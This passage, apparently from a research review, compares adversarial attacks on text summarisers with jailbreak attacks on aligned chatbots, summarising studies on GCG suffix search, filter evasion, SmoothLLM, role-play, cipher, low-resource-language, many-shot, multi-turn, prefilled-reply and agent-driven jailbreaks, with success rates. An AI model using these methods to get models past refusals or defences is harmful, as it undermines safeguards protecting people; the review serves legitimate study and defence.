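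Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues tested this on 71,763 articles in which the names had been swapped for names associated with other nationalities. With BART, the share of summaries giving the wrong nationality fell from 5.61% to 1.76% overall and from 13.41% to 4.42% for Asian countries, but ROUGE-1 on ordinary news also fell, from 43.45 to 40.02. Paraphrasing the training articles by translating them into German and back reduced the overall share only to 3.96%. Flan-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions, had little room to improve. Its share fell from 0.76% to 0.72%, and its ROUGE-1 fell by about two points.

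Their second test, for political slant, is less convincing. It adds up the emotional charge of the words in a summary, and BART's total fell from 2.09 to 0.92. But the measure doesn't account for context, and it scored one headline that Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues considered slanted at zero. Bad summaries can also score well. When they raised ε to 0.1 in Flan-T5, the charge was at its lowest, but ROUGE-1 fell from 44.81 to 14.52.

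AdvSumm is still interesting for the wider question because training against perturbations changed a behaviour that the training did not specifically target. It is only a partial precedent for this kind of carry-over, because bias and accuracy both concern a summary's content, and Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues did not measure whether the models became harder to attack. Their method also relies on a separate encoder, which most current chatbots lack.

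Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether one kind of robustness predicts another result in *FRSUM*. They gave a model an article and the start of its reference summary, up to a name or number. The model failed if it assigned a higher probability to another name or number from the article than to the correct one. They did not change the article, so this is an attack only in a loose sense. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, failure rates ranged from 22.4% for the pretrained model PEGASUS to 53.1% for a transformer without pretraining.

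Wu and colleagues compared these rates with the share of each model's summaries that people had judged unfaithful to the article. Across five models and two datasets, the rank correlation was 0.60. The agreement was closer within each dataset. The two rankings were identical on XSum and differed on CNN/DailyMail only in the order of two neighbouring models.

A simple alternative explanation is that better models do better on everything. Ranking the five models by ROUGE on XSum gives the same order again. Anyone who finds that robust summarisers also refuse reliably will have to rule out this explanation too, for instance by comparing models of similar general ability.

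FRSUM uses gradients to change the encoder's output so that the correct name or number becomes less likely, and trains the model to prefer the correct one anyway. Two annotators counted factual errors in 100 summaries from each dataset. T5's average count fell from 30 to 17.5 on CNN/DailyMail and from 103.5 to 92.5 on XSum. Such counts are better evidence of improvement than ROUGE because they come from people checking facts.

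### Edits to opening sentences

News summarisers rely heavily on the beginning of an article. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) exploited this without gradients. They gave models several articles at once, edited the opening sentences of the first, and counted how often those sentences still contributed to the summary. The table shows some of their results on Multi-News, a collection of grouped news articles.

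| Edit | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Deleting characters | 17.4% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 36.2% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Replacing words with lookalike characters | 16.3% | 36.6% | 64.7% | 32.9% |
| Moving the first article to the end | 10.9% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 11.9% |

Typos and synonyms that made BART drop most of the sentences had almost no effect on the chatbots of 2024. Lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, still worked on them, because the model receives quite different tokens even though the word looks the same to a person. The last row is harder to interpret as a failure, since it may be reasonable to leave out the opening sentences of an article that now comes last. The measure also does not record whether the resulting summary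 was misleading.

### Newer language models under noise

Recent tests of language models as summarisers mostly use random typos, word substitutions or paraphrases. Tests of this kind measure typical sensitivity to edits, whereas gradient attacks such as SummAttacker measure sensitivity nearer the worst case, so the results are not directly comparable.

Newer models often look steady on average scores. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) had GPT-4o write patent abstracts from the patents' claims, a task close to summarising. ROUGE fell from 0.30 to 0.28 with typos and to 0.26 when a language model substituted words that fitted the context. *PATENTWRITER* treats these drops as small, but the second is a relative drop of about 13%, slightly more than the loss in SSTIA from a single well-chosen word. A substitute that fits the context may also change the meaning, and then the abstract should change too.

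Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, argue that average scores can hide the failures that matter, because a summary may stay much the same overall but get one name, number or conclusion wrong. They fine-tuned small models with different robustness methods, then altered the articles with typos and deletions, synonyms or paraphrases. Mistral-7B, trained with an existing method, SMART, lost 9% of its ROUGE-L score on biomedical articles with typos and deletions, 6% with synonyms and 22% with paraphrases. With their method, which penalises the parts of a summary that drift furthest in meaning, the paraphrase loss was 9% and the other two barely changed.

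Their results also show how much two measures of the same summaries can differ. BERTScore compares texts by the embeddings of their words, so a reworded summary can still score highly. When SMART-trained Mistral-7B was given articles with typos and deletions, its ROUGE-L hardly fell, but the BERTScore between its old and new summaries was only about 0.48. For T5 trained with the new method, ROUGE-L fell by 32%, but the BERTScore between its old and new summaries was about 0.87. Either model could therefore appear to be the more robust one if only one of these measures were reported.

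*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared summaries of medical conversations made from human transcripts with summaries made from automatic transcripts, which contain speech-recognition errors. BERTScore showed no significant difference, but a language-model judge, whose ratings correlated well with those of medical experts, scored the summaries of automatic transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average.

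Chatbots are also harder to test because they usually choose words partly at random. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had a Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. BERTScore against the reference summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. If a researcher compared one summary from before adding a typo with one from after, the scores could differ by 0.3 even if the typo had no effect. Seq2Sick and AdvSumm largely avoid this problem because their models used beam search, which gives the same output for the same input. A noise test on a chatbot needs several summaries of each version of the article, and the difference between versions has to exceed the difference between runs.

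Results from other tasks suggest that noise remains a problem for stronger models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that the best models were 99.36% consistent under perturbation when questions had fixed answers, but the best score on open-ended questions was 71.35%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to summarisation, which is also open-ended, though some of the inconsistency may come from random word choice. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost about as much accuracy under perturbation as open-weight models did.

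*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the tested models on clean questions, but keyboard typos lowered its accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned at length before answering, the largest drop among the leading models. This is some evidence against the conjecture that more capable models will be more robust to perturbations. However, the conjecture was based on rare words, and a wider vocabulary may not help much with typos, which break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens.

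In all these tests, a stable output counts as a good one. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) instead made edits that changed a report's meaning, such as "mild" to "severe", so a good summary should change too. Six models summarised 300 radiology reports for patients, before and after edits that replaced one to 16 terms or removed whole findings.

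GPT-5-mini did best overall, but its summaries fully reflected the replaced terms in only about 40% of cases, partly reflected them in another 42% or 43%, and did not reflect them at all in the remaining cases, nearly a fifth. Changes to anatomical terms were missing 23.7% of the time, and changes to diagnostic certainty were missing 22.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini handled removed findings better, reflecting the removal in 87% to 90% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well on removals, but when terms were replaced, it preserved the unedited facts in 70% to 76% of summaries, compared with 85% to 86% for GPT-5-mini.

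These figures are approximate. Another language model, GPT-5, did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with two radiologists, although they agreed with each other no more often. Some of the edits were deliberately implausible, such as replacing a blood clot with a collapsed lung, and each model summarised each version only once. But the experiment identifies a weakness that would look like robustness in a synonym test, because a summariser that ignores the difference between "mild" and "severe" will also ignore the difference between "attorney" and "barrister".

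GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are trained to refuse some requests, unlike the summarisers attacked in *Seq2Sick*. Summarising a radiology report is not such a request, so the experiment measured only the content of their summaries.

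## Gradient attacks on refusal in controlled experiments

One of the first attempts to use gradient search against aligned chatbots mostly failed. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used two existing white-box text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make models produce a chosen toxic word or short phrase. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens, but only inside the user's message. The chat software then inserted a fixed marker before the model's reply, so the attacker did not control the last tokens the model read. Earlier tests of ARCA had allowed that control, which makes the attack much easier.

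The table gives the success rates with the added tokens before or after the user's question.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (neither chat-trained nor aligned) | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA (chat-trained, not aligned) | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna (aligned) | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

A low success rate could mean either that the model was robust or that the search was weak. With the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no alignment training to protect it. The fall from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna therefore may not be evidence that alignment works.

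### Testing the search itself

To tell these explanations apart, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket if the preceding text opened one before the name. They used brute force to find contexts that produced such rare continuations, with a probability of about one in a million, and then checked whether ARCA and GBDA could find any context with the same effect.

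ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA only 9.5%. Every problem had a solution, so the failures were due to the search methods.

This is good evidence that the attacks were too weak to measure robustness. It doesn't show that Vicuna had a weakness that a better attack could find, because the problems used GPT-2 and mostly harmless tokens. For evidence of such weaknesses, Carlini and colleagues relied on images. A multimodal model converts a picture into vectors and feeds them to the language model alongside the text embeddings, so the attacker doesn't have to search over discrete tokens. Their image attack made all four multimodal models they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time, usually with small changes to the starting image.

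Some input vectors could make an aligned language model produce harmful text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that text inputs could do the same if search methods improved. Success with image vectors did not guarantee this, because they can take values that match no token. Support for the conjecture came about a month later.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The improved search was GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published in July 2023. The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a suffix that minimises:

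loss = −log p(affirmative opening | request, suffix)

The attacker targets only the opening of the reply. Many different replies could fulfil a request, so targeting one complete text would be needlessly hard, and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue complying. The target opening also restates the request, because a search for a suffix that produces only a word of agreement might find one that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

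At each step, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps throughout the suffix, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. Suppose the opening has a probability of one in a million, which is a loss of 13.8, and the attacker tries three shortlisted swaps. If the resulting losses are 13.9, 13.1 and 12.7, the first swap has raised the loss despite being shortlisted, and the attacker keeps the third, which roughly triples the probability.

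AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works nearly the same way, but at each step it picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on Vicuna and Llama 2, using the same number of model evaluations per step.

| Task | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Llama 2: GCG | Llama 2: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful text | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
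| Comply with a request, using a suffix made for it | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Comply with new requests, using one shared suffix | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

GCG's better search made little difference to compliance on Vicuna, where AutoPrompt did almost as well. Targeting an affirmative opening was not enough on its own, however, because GBDA succeeded only 4% to 6% of the time on the same model. The choice of search method mattered much more on Llama 2, and for forcing exact texts on either model.

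Zou and colleagues optimised the shared suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, which makes it a universal jailbreak. Oddly, it worked better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for individual requests, possibly because a search over many requests is less likely to settle on a suffix that lowers the loss without helping the attack.

Zou and colleagues also tested suffixes optimised on open models against five commercial models, using 388 harmful requests. These models are now several generations old, so the success rates are of historical interest.

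| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Part of the rise in the last row comes from making more attempts. Success was also counted more leniently for PaLM 2 than for the other models, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. They suggest that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the high rates partly reflect Vicuna's similarity to those models.

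Some of the remaining failures were due more to the wording of the request than to the suffix. One researcher reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all then succeeded. An attack that combines an optimised suffix with a reworded request is partly a prompt-level jailbreak, so its success isn't entirely due to gradient-based optimisation.

### How GCG compares with attacks on summarisers

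GCG uses much the same machinery as Seq2Sick and SummAttacker, the attacks on summarisers, but for a different purpose.

| | Seq2Sick and SummAttacker | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An output unlike the original or reference summary, or one containing chosen keywords | A reply that opens by agreeing |
| Role of the gradient | Guides or ranks word replacements | Shortlists token replacements |
| What changes | A few words of the article | An added suffix, while the request stays the same |
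| Must the meaning survive? | Yes, or the old summary would no longer be right | Only the meaning of the request, since the suffix can be nonsense |
| Inputs attacked at once | One article | One request or many |
| Measure of success | Fall in ROUGE, or a summary that meets the attacker's condition | Share of requests with which the model tries to comply |

Seq2Sick's keyword attack is most comparable to the version of GCG that forces an exact text, since both push the model towards chosen words. GCG had the higher success rate, although its target texts averaged 16 tokens and Seq2Sick's hardest test used only three keywords. But Seq2Sick penalised every change to the article, whereas GCG could fill the whole user message with any tokens. The models and search methods also differed, so the figures don't show that refusal is easier to break than summarisation. Zou and colleagues measured only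 harmful output, so their results don't show how Vicuna or Llama 2 would summarise an article under a similar attack.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue that a perturbation budget has little value for chatbots, because nobody inspects the input and the attacker gains nothing by hiding the change. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as typical attacks on image classifiers.

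A limit on computation also discourages long suffixes to some extent. Each added token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, but the attacker can still try only the same number of them, so a longer suffix may turn out worse. With images, by contrast, a larger perturbation budget includes every option in a smaller one and takes no more computation to search. Unlike a one-word budget, a limit on computation does not help preserve the input's meaning, so a study that limited only computation would work for refusal but would be hard to interpret for summaries.

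### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

Image attacks were much easier to find than GCG's suffixes, but two 2024 studies had little success transferring the image attacks between models. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues argued that the suffixes transfer better because they act on text, which all models share, while image attacks act on one model's internal vectors.

In their proof for two equivalent networks, the first computes its output as w · r, where r is its internal representation and w is a list of weights. The second stores a rotated version of r and rotates its weights to match. If an attacker adds a vector d to the internal representation, the outputs change by different amounts:

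first network: w · d

second network: w · (Qd), where Q is the rotation

In two dimensions, let w and d both be (1, 0). The first network's output rises by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qd is (0, 1) and the second network's output doesn't change. With 4,096 dimensions and a random rotation, the chance that the second network's output rises or falls by even a tenth as much as the first's is less than three in a billion, according to the paper's bound.

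Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting points. Noise added to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Noise added to the internal layers mostly failed on other classifiers, though it sometimes worked at the first layer, possibly because the representations had not yet diverged much there.

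If this explanation is right, internal attacks should also transfer between models with similar representations. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one Llama 3 model into 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts had mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between these versions, and many were as successful on the new model as on the one they were made for. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for unrelated ones.

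A second similarity measure, CKA, was less informative because it was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. This makes sense if rotation is the main obstacle, because rotating one model's representations leaves the CKA score unchanged but stops a soft prompt from working.

Images behave like internal attacks because each model has a different adapter, a small network that turns pictures into vectors for the language model. When Gupta and colleagues bypassed the adapter and optimised its output vectors directly, the attacks did transfer. Text suffixes also seemed to transfer better between multimodal models built on the same language model.

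The evidence on language models is less solid than the rest because a soft prompt's success varied a lot between random runs, even on the model it was made for. But the distinction is also useful for summarisation research. A swapped synonym changes the shared input, so it could plausibly mislead several summarisers, while AdvSumm's changes to an encoder's vectors would probably harm only the model they were computed for or closely related models.

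### Perplexity filters

GCG ignores whether the tokens it chooses form a sentence, so its suffixes have very high perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured a perplexity of about 288,000 for GCG suffixes made on Vicuna, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary users' prompts.

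Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain harmful request in their benchmark. A second version checked prompts in short stretches, so that a fluent request couldn't hide a garbled suffix. Against GCG attacks on five open models, at most 1% of prompts got past the first filter and none got past the second, but the first also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions and the second about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject one harmless query in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

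An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss. As they increased the penalty, the attack soon succeeded less often than the harmful requests did with no suffix. They would have expected a similar search on images to meet both aims easily. They concluded that the filter might be strong or that text search might still be weak, the same ambiguity Carlini and colleagues had faced.

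Zhu and colleagues built a gradient attack that chooses each token for readability as well as effect. They tested it against a filter strict enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate on new requests from 96% to 0%, but their attack still succeeded 88% of the time. To bring that rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. These success rates are probably somewhat high, because they come from a program that looks for set phrases of refusal. When Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the program overestimated success by about 10% on Vicuna.

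The readable suffixes also resembled jailbreaks that people write, even though the search started without any examples of them. Zhu and colleagues trace some of the suffixes to competing objectives and others to mismatched generalisation. A gradient search that has to produce fluent text can apparently find the same weaknesses that people exploit, so how an attacker found a jailbreak is a poor guide to why it works. The idea that optimised suffixes exploit a separate weakness, a lack of robustness to small disturbances, may be true only of gibberish ones.

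*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that fluent universal suffixes passed filters tuned to detect GCG's gibberish, but lost this advantage against a filter that classified outputs by meaning.

### Paraphrases and random changes

Altering the prompt before the model reads it can also disrupt a suffix. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, which usually removed the suffix but kept the request. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. In a white-box test, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made a paraphrasing model return an attack string intact, so an attacker who knows the paraphraser may be able to attack it too.

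They also split tokens into smaller pieces at random, which changes the tokens the model receives but not the text. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%, but the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered rose from 6% to 11%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that random disturbance can weaken refusal slightly even without optimisation. This is one of the few results here that resembles a noise test on a summariser.

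In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing about 10% of the characters in an optimised suffix could reduce GCG's success rate to below 1%, and they built a defence on this fragility. A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains such a suffix or where it is, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes characters throughout each. The model answers every copy, a judge marks which replies are harmful, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

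Voting across several altered copies makes the defence much more reliable than using a single copy. Suppose the attack survives in each copy independently with a probability of 20%. With nine copies, it has about a 2% chance of surviving in the five or more needed to win the vote. Robey and colleagues derive a general formula by assuming that a suffix stops working as soon as a certain number of its characters change. Real suffixes don't have such a sharp threshold, so the formula is an approximation and doesn't guarantee protection against every attack.

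In their experiments, GCG had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacements, both rates fell below 1%. The defence also has costs:

- The model has to answer each prompt several times. This is still cheap compared with the roughly 256,000 queries that GCG needs to produce one suffix.
- Ordinary performance suffers. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. In a later variant, the model answers the original prompt if the vote finds no attack, which removed the loss on a test of following instructions.
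- The vote relies on a judge that recognises harmful replies. If that judge were perfect, the defender could simply use it to block them.

SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes and refines readable prompts. It roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) likewise describes random character changes as effective against GCG but only moderately protective against prompt-level jailbreaks. Readable prompts work through their meaning, which a few changed characters leave mostly intact.

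For SmoothLLM to work, the model has to be sensitive enough to small changes in the prompt that the adversarial suffix stops working, but robust enough to understand an ordinary request full of typos. A model that handled noisy articles well would probably lose less ordinary performance under this defence. Robustness in everyday tasks could therefore help to protect refusal, but only as part of the defence, and it would not show that the model refuses reliably by itself.

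Robey and colleagues also tested an attack adapted to their defence. An attacker can't compute gradients through random character changes and a vote, so the team optimised suffixes against a smoother stand-in and tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. One failed attack by the defence's own designers is weak evidence that the defence is robust, since the search may have missed suffixes that work, as it did in the tests on GPT-2. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) later reported that short, fluent suffixes could still work against both perplexity filters and SmoothLLM's random changes.

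### Attacks designed by AI agents

By 2026, AI agents could improve the search. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 published white-box methods devised new ones that outperformed all of them, mostly by recombining and tuning known ideas. On an open safety classifier, the best new method succeeded on 80% of unseen harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also report early success in automating attacks on their own defences.

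*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive such automated attacks. This seems reasonable, since defences have often looked strong only because the search for attacks was weak. The same concern applies to robust summarisers such as DASum, whose designers tested it on the same attack they used to train it.

Some of the agents' best methods came from a task unrelated to harm, in which they practised forcing models to output random tokens. The methods then worked for prompt injection against a different model trained to resist it. Because this kind of search doesn't depend on refusal, researchers could also run it against a model's summaries, with the same limit on computation.

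## Comparative tests of jailbreaks written as ordinary prompts

Most prompt-level jailbreaks need only black-box access, so researchers can try the same ones on many models. Several large comparisons appeared in 2025 and 2026.

### What each family exploits

*From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng) sorts 43 attacks by the weakness each exploits. Most prompt-level jailbreaks fall into five overlapping families.

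In role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character without rules, or to write a story in which the forbidden information comes up. Persuasion uses tactics that also work on people, such as flattery, an appeal to authority or a claim to be doing research. Both exploit patterns the model learned from human writing, where characters act consistently and experts answer their colleagues' questions.

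An attacker can also write the request in a cipher, as computer code, or in a language with little training text, such as Zulu. These requests exploit mismatched generalisation, as did the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4. They work only if the model can decode them.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, an ability called in-context learning, and tend to continue this one. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 50, 100 and 200 such exchanges.

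In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several messages. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a systematisation of 272 studies, that a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss the attack because no single message has to look alarming.

The last family consists of prompts written by another model. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites the request, a judge model assesses the target's reply, and the attacker model tries again. TAP adds a branching search over several rewrites. This family is defined by how the prompts are produced rather than why they work. PAIR's attacker model relies on emotional manipulation, fictional scenarios and role-play, much as a person would.

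None of these families depends mainly on sensitivity to small changes. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classifies "prompt attacks" separately from attacks that add noise, reorder words or swap in synonyms.

### Which attacks work on which models

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models. They used 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories taken from five companies' usage policies. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies. Attacks that use a helper model to revise the prompt could make up to 50 revisions per question. The table gives some of the success rates.

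| Attack | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (question asked directly) | 38% | 49% | 39% | 42% |
| AIM, a popular role-play template | 62% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Base64, a standard text encoding | 49% | 49% | 1% | 16% |
| Translation into Zulu | 76% | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request and replaces words | 79% | 74% | 32% | 63% |
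| PAIR | 80% | 92% | 41% | 64% |
| TAP | 71% | 76% | 43% | 65% |
| LAA, a template improved by random search | 74% | 100% | 55% | 87% |

Without any attack, the models answered 42% of the questions, mainly because company policies also forbid fairly mild things. They answered 94% of the questions about concealing the use of AI and 3% of those about illegal activities. Averaged over all the attacks, the rates for these two categories were 67% and 42%, respectively. Jailbreaks therefore made the models much more likely to answer the serious questions and less likely to answer the mild ones, but neither effect is visible in an overall average.

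AIM clearly backfired on Llama 3.1, which answered 39% of the questions when asked directly and none when they came inside the template. Chu and colleagues suggest that strongly aligned models have learned to reject well-known templates, whatever the question. If so, the result shows that Llama 3.1 recognises this template, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists role-play in general.

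Attacks using encodings or Zulu worked best on the more capable models. Zulu succeeded more than three-quarters of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but at most 21% of the time on the open models small enough to run locally. On most of those open models, it succeeded less often than using no attack, probably because the models couldn't read the question. This supports half of the earlier conjecture about capability, that a model which understands more inputs also understands more disguised requests.

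Chu and colleagues then added eight external defences. Prompt Guard, a small classifier that detects jailbreak prompts, cut the success rates of both AIM and LAA to zero but lowered TAP's only from 65% to 59%. With all eight defences active, every attack that started from a human-written template failed, while DrAttack still succeeded 36% of the time, TAP 19% and PAIR 16%. Templates look alike, so a classifier can learn to detect them, whereas PAIR and TAP generate a new and fairly natural prompt each time.

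Template-based attacks may deserve more attention than Chu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that researchers should give them a lower priority. Hong and colleagues tested 16 black-box attacks on GPT-5.2 and found an average success rate of only 4.7%, but GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates human-written templates, succeeded 41.8% of the time. A company would therefore be relying on its external classifier to stop attacks that the model itself still often fails to resist.

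External defences also interfere with harmless requests. One of Hong and colleagues' filters replaced any output that contained a phrase from a fixed list or looked like a refusal. On hosted models it cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points. That filter was crude, and trained classifiers can do much better. Still, a success rate under eight stacked defences is of little use without a similar test on harmless requests.

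### Which traits of a model matter

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, focused more on the models than on the attacks. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five collections, which took 4.6 million calls to the models. A safety model judged each reply nine times, and the majority verdict counted.

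The 56 jailbreak techniques in the study came ready-made in two of the prompt collections, and Li, Zhen and colleagues compared them individually on only eight models. The three most successful kinds were role-play, instructions that rule out a refusal or dictate an agreeable opening, and GCG suffixes optimised on other models. AIM, the template that failed completely on Llama 3.1, succeeded every time on four of the eight models, including Google's Gemma 3, which belongs to one of the safest model families overall. A model's resistance to a given template seems to depend on what its developer happened to train against.

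They also wrote short passages imitating the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had already accepted the request. Such a passage raised the average success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's message, but by 35 to 41 points at the start of the model's own reply. Carlini and colleagues had not let their attacker write in the model's reply.

An attacker can write the start of the model's reply on any open model, and on some commercial services that offer this as a feature. On one standard set of harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. The attack is strong, but it depends partly on the interface, and a company can remove the feature.

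The overall ranking should be read with care for the same reason. It largely reflects how the models handle a planted opening, because Li, Zhen and colleagues scored each model on each prompt collection by its highest success rate over all the positions and strengths of these passages. The three safest models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

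Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. Since larger models usually summarise better, this is a reason to doubt that good summarising would predict reliable refusal, at least among open models.

Later training could make attacks much more successful, even when it wasn't meant to affect refusal. Developers often teach a model to reason by training it on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a process called distillation. After Llama 3.1 70B was trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the success rate of attacks placed at the end of the user's message rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on one collection.

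Reasoning had mixed effects. All three of the safest models can reason at length before answering, and doing so consistently helped against planted openings, since the model sometimes reconsidered. Without planted openings, four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off scored as less safe with it on. On one collection, their rate of unsafe replies was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without. Most of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful. If only final answers are counted, the rate with reasoning on is 10.8%. Whether harmful reasoning followed by a refusal is a failure depends on whether the user can read the reasoning.

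These tests compare finished products whose developers used different data and put different amounts of effort into safety. Li, Zhen and colleagues accept that they can't isolate the effect of a model's architecture, for example. The distillation result is better evidence than the ranking because it comes from comparing a model with its own earlier version.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP need software to pass prompts and scores between models. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used almost no such software in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave a reasoning model a harmful goal and written instructions to jailbreak another model, then ran an unsupervised ten-turn conversation between the two. The target's context included the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to the harmful request gradually.

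Four models attacked nine target models using 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and poisons. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The main reported attack success rate was 97.14%.

The 97% figure means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded, or the rate at which a typical model complied. In cybercrime, the subject where the attackers did best, 7.9% of all the targets' replies received the top score.

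The results for single targets are more informative, though each still counts a request as successful if any of the four attackers managed it:

| Target | Requests that reached the top harm score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

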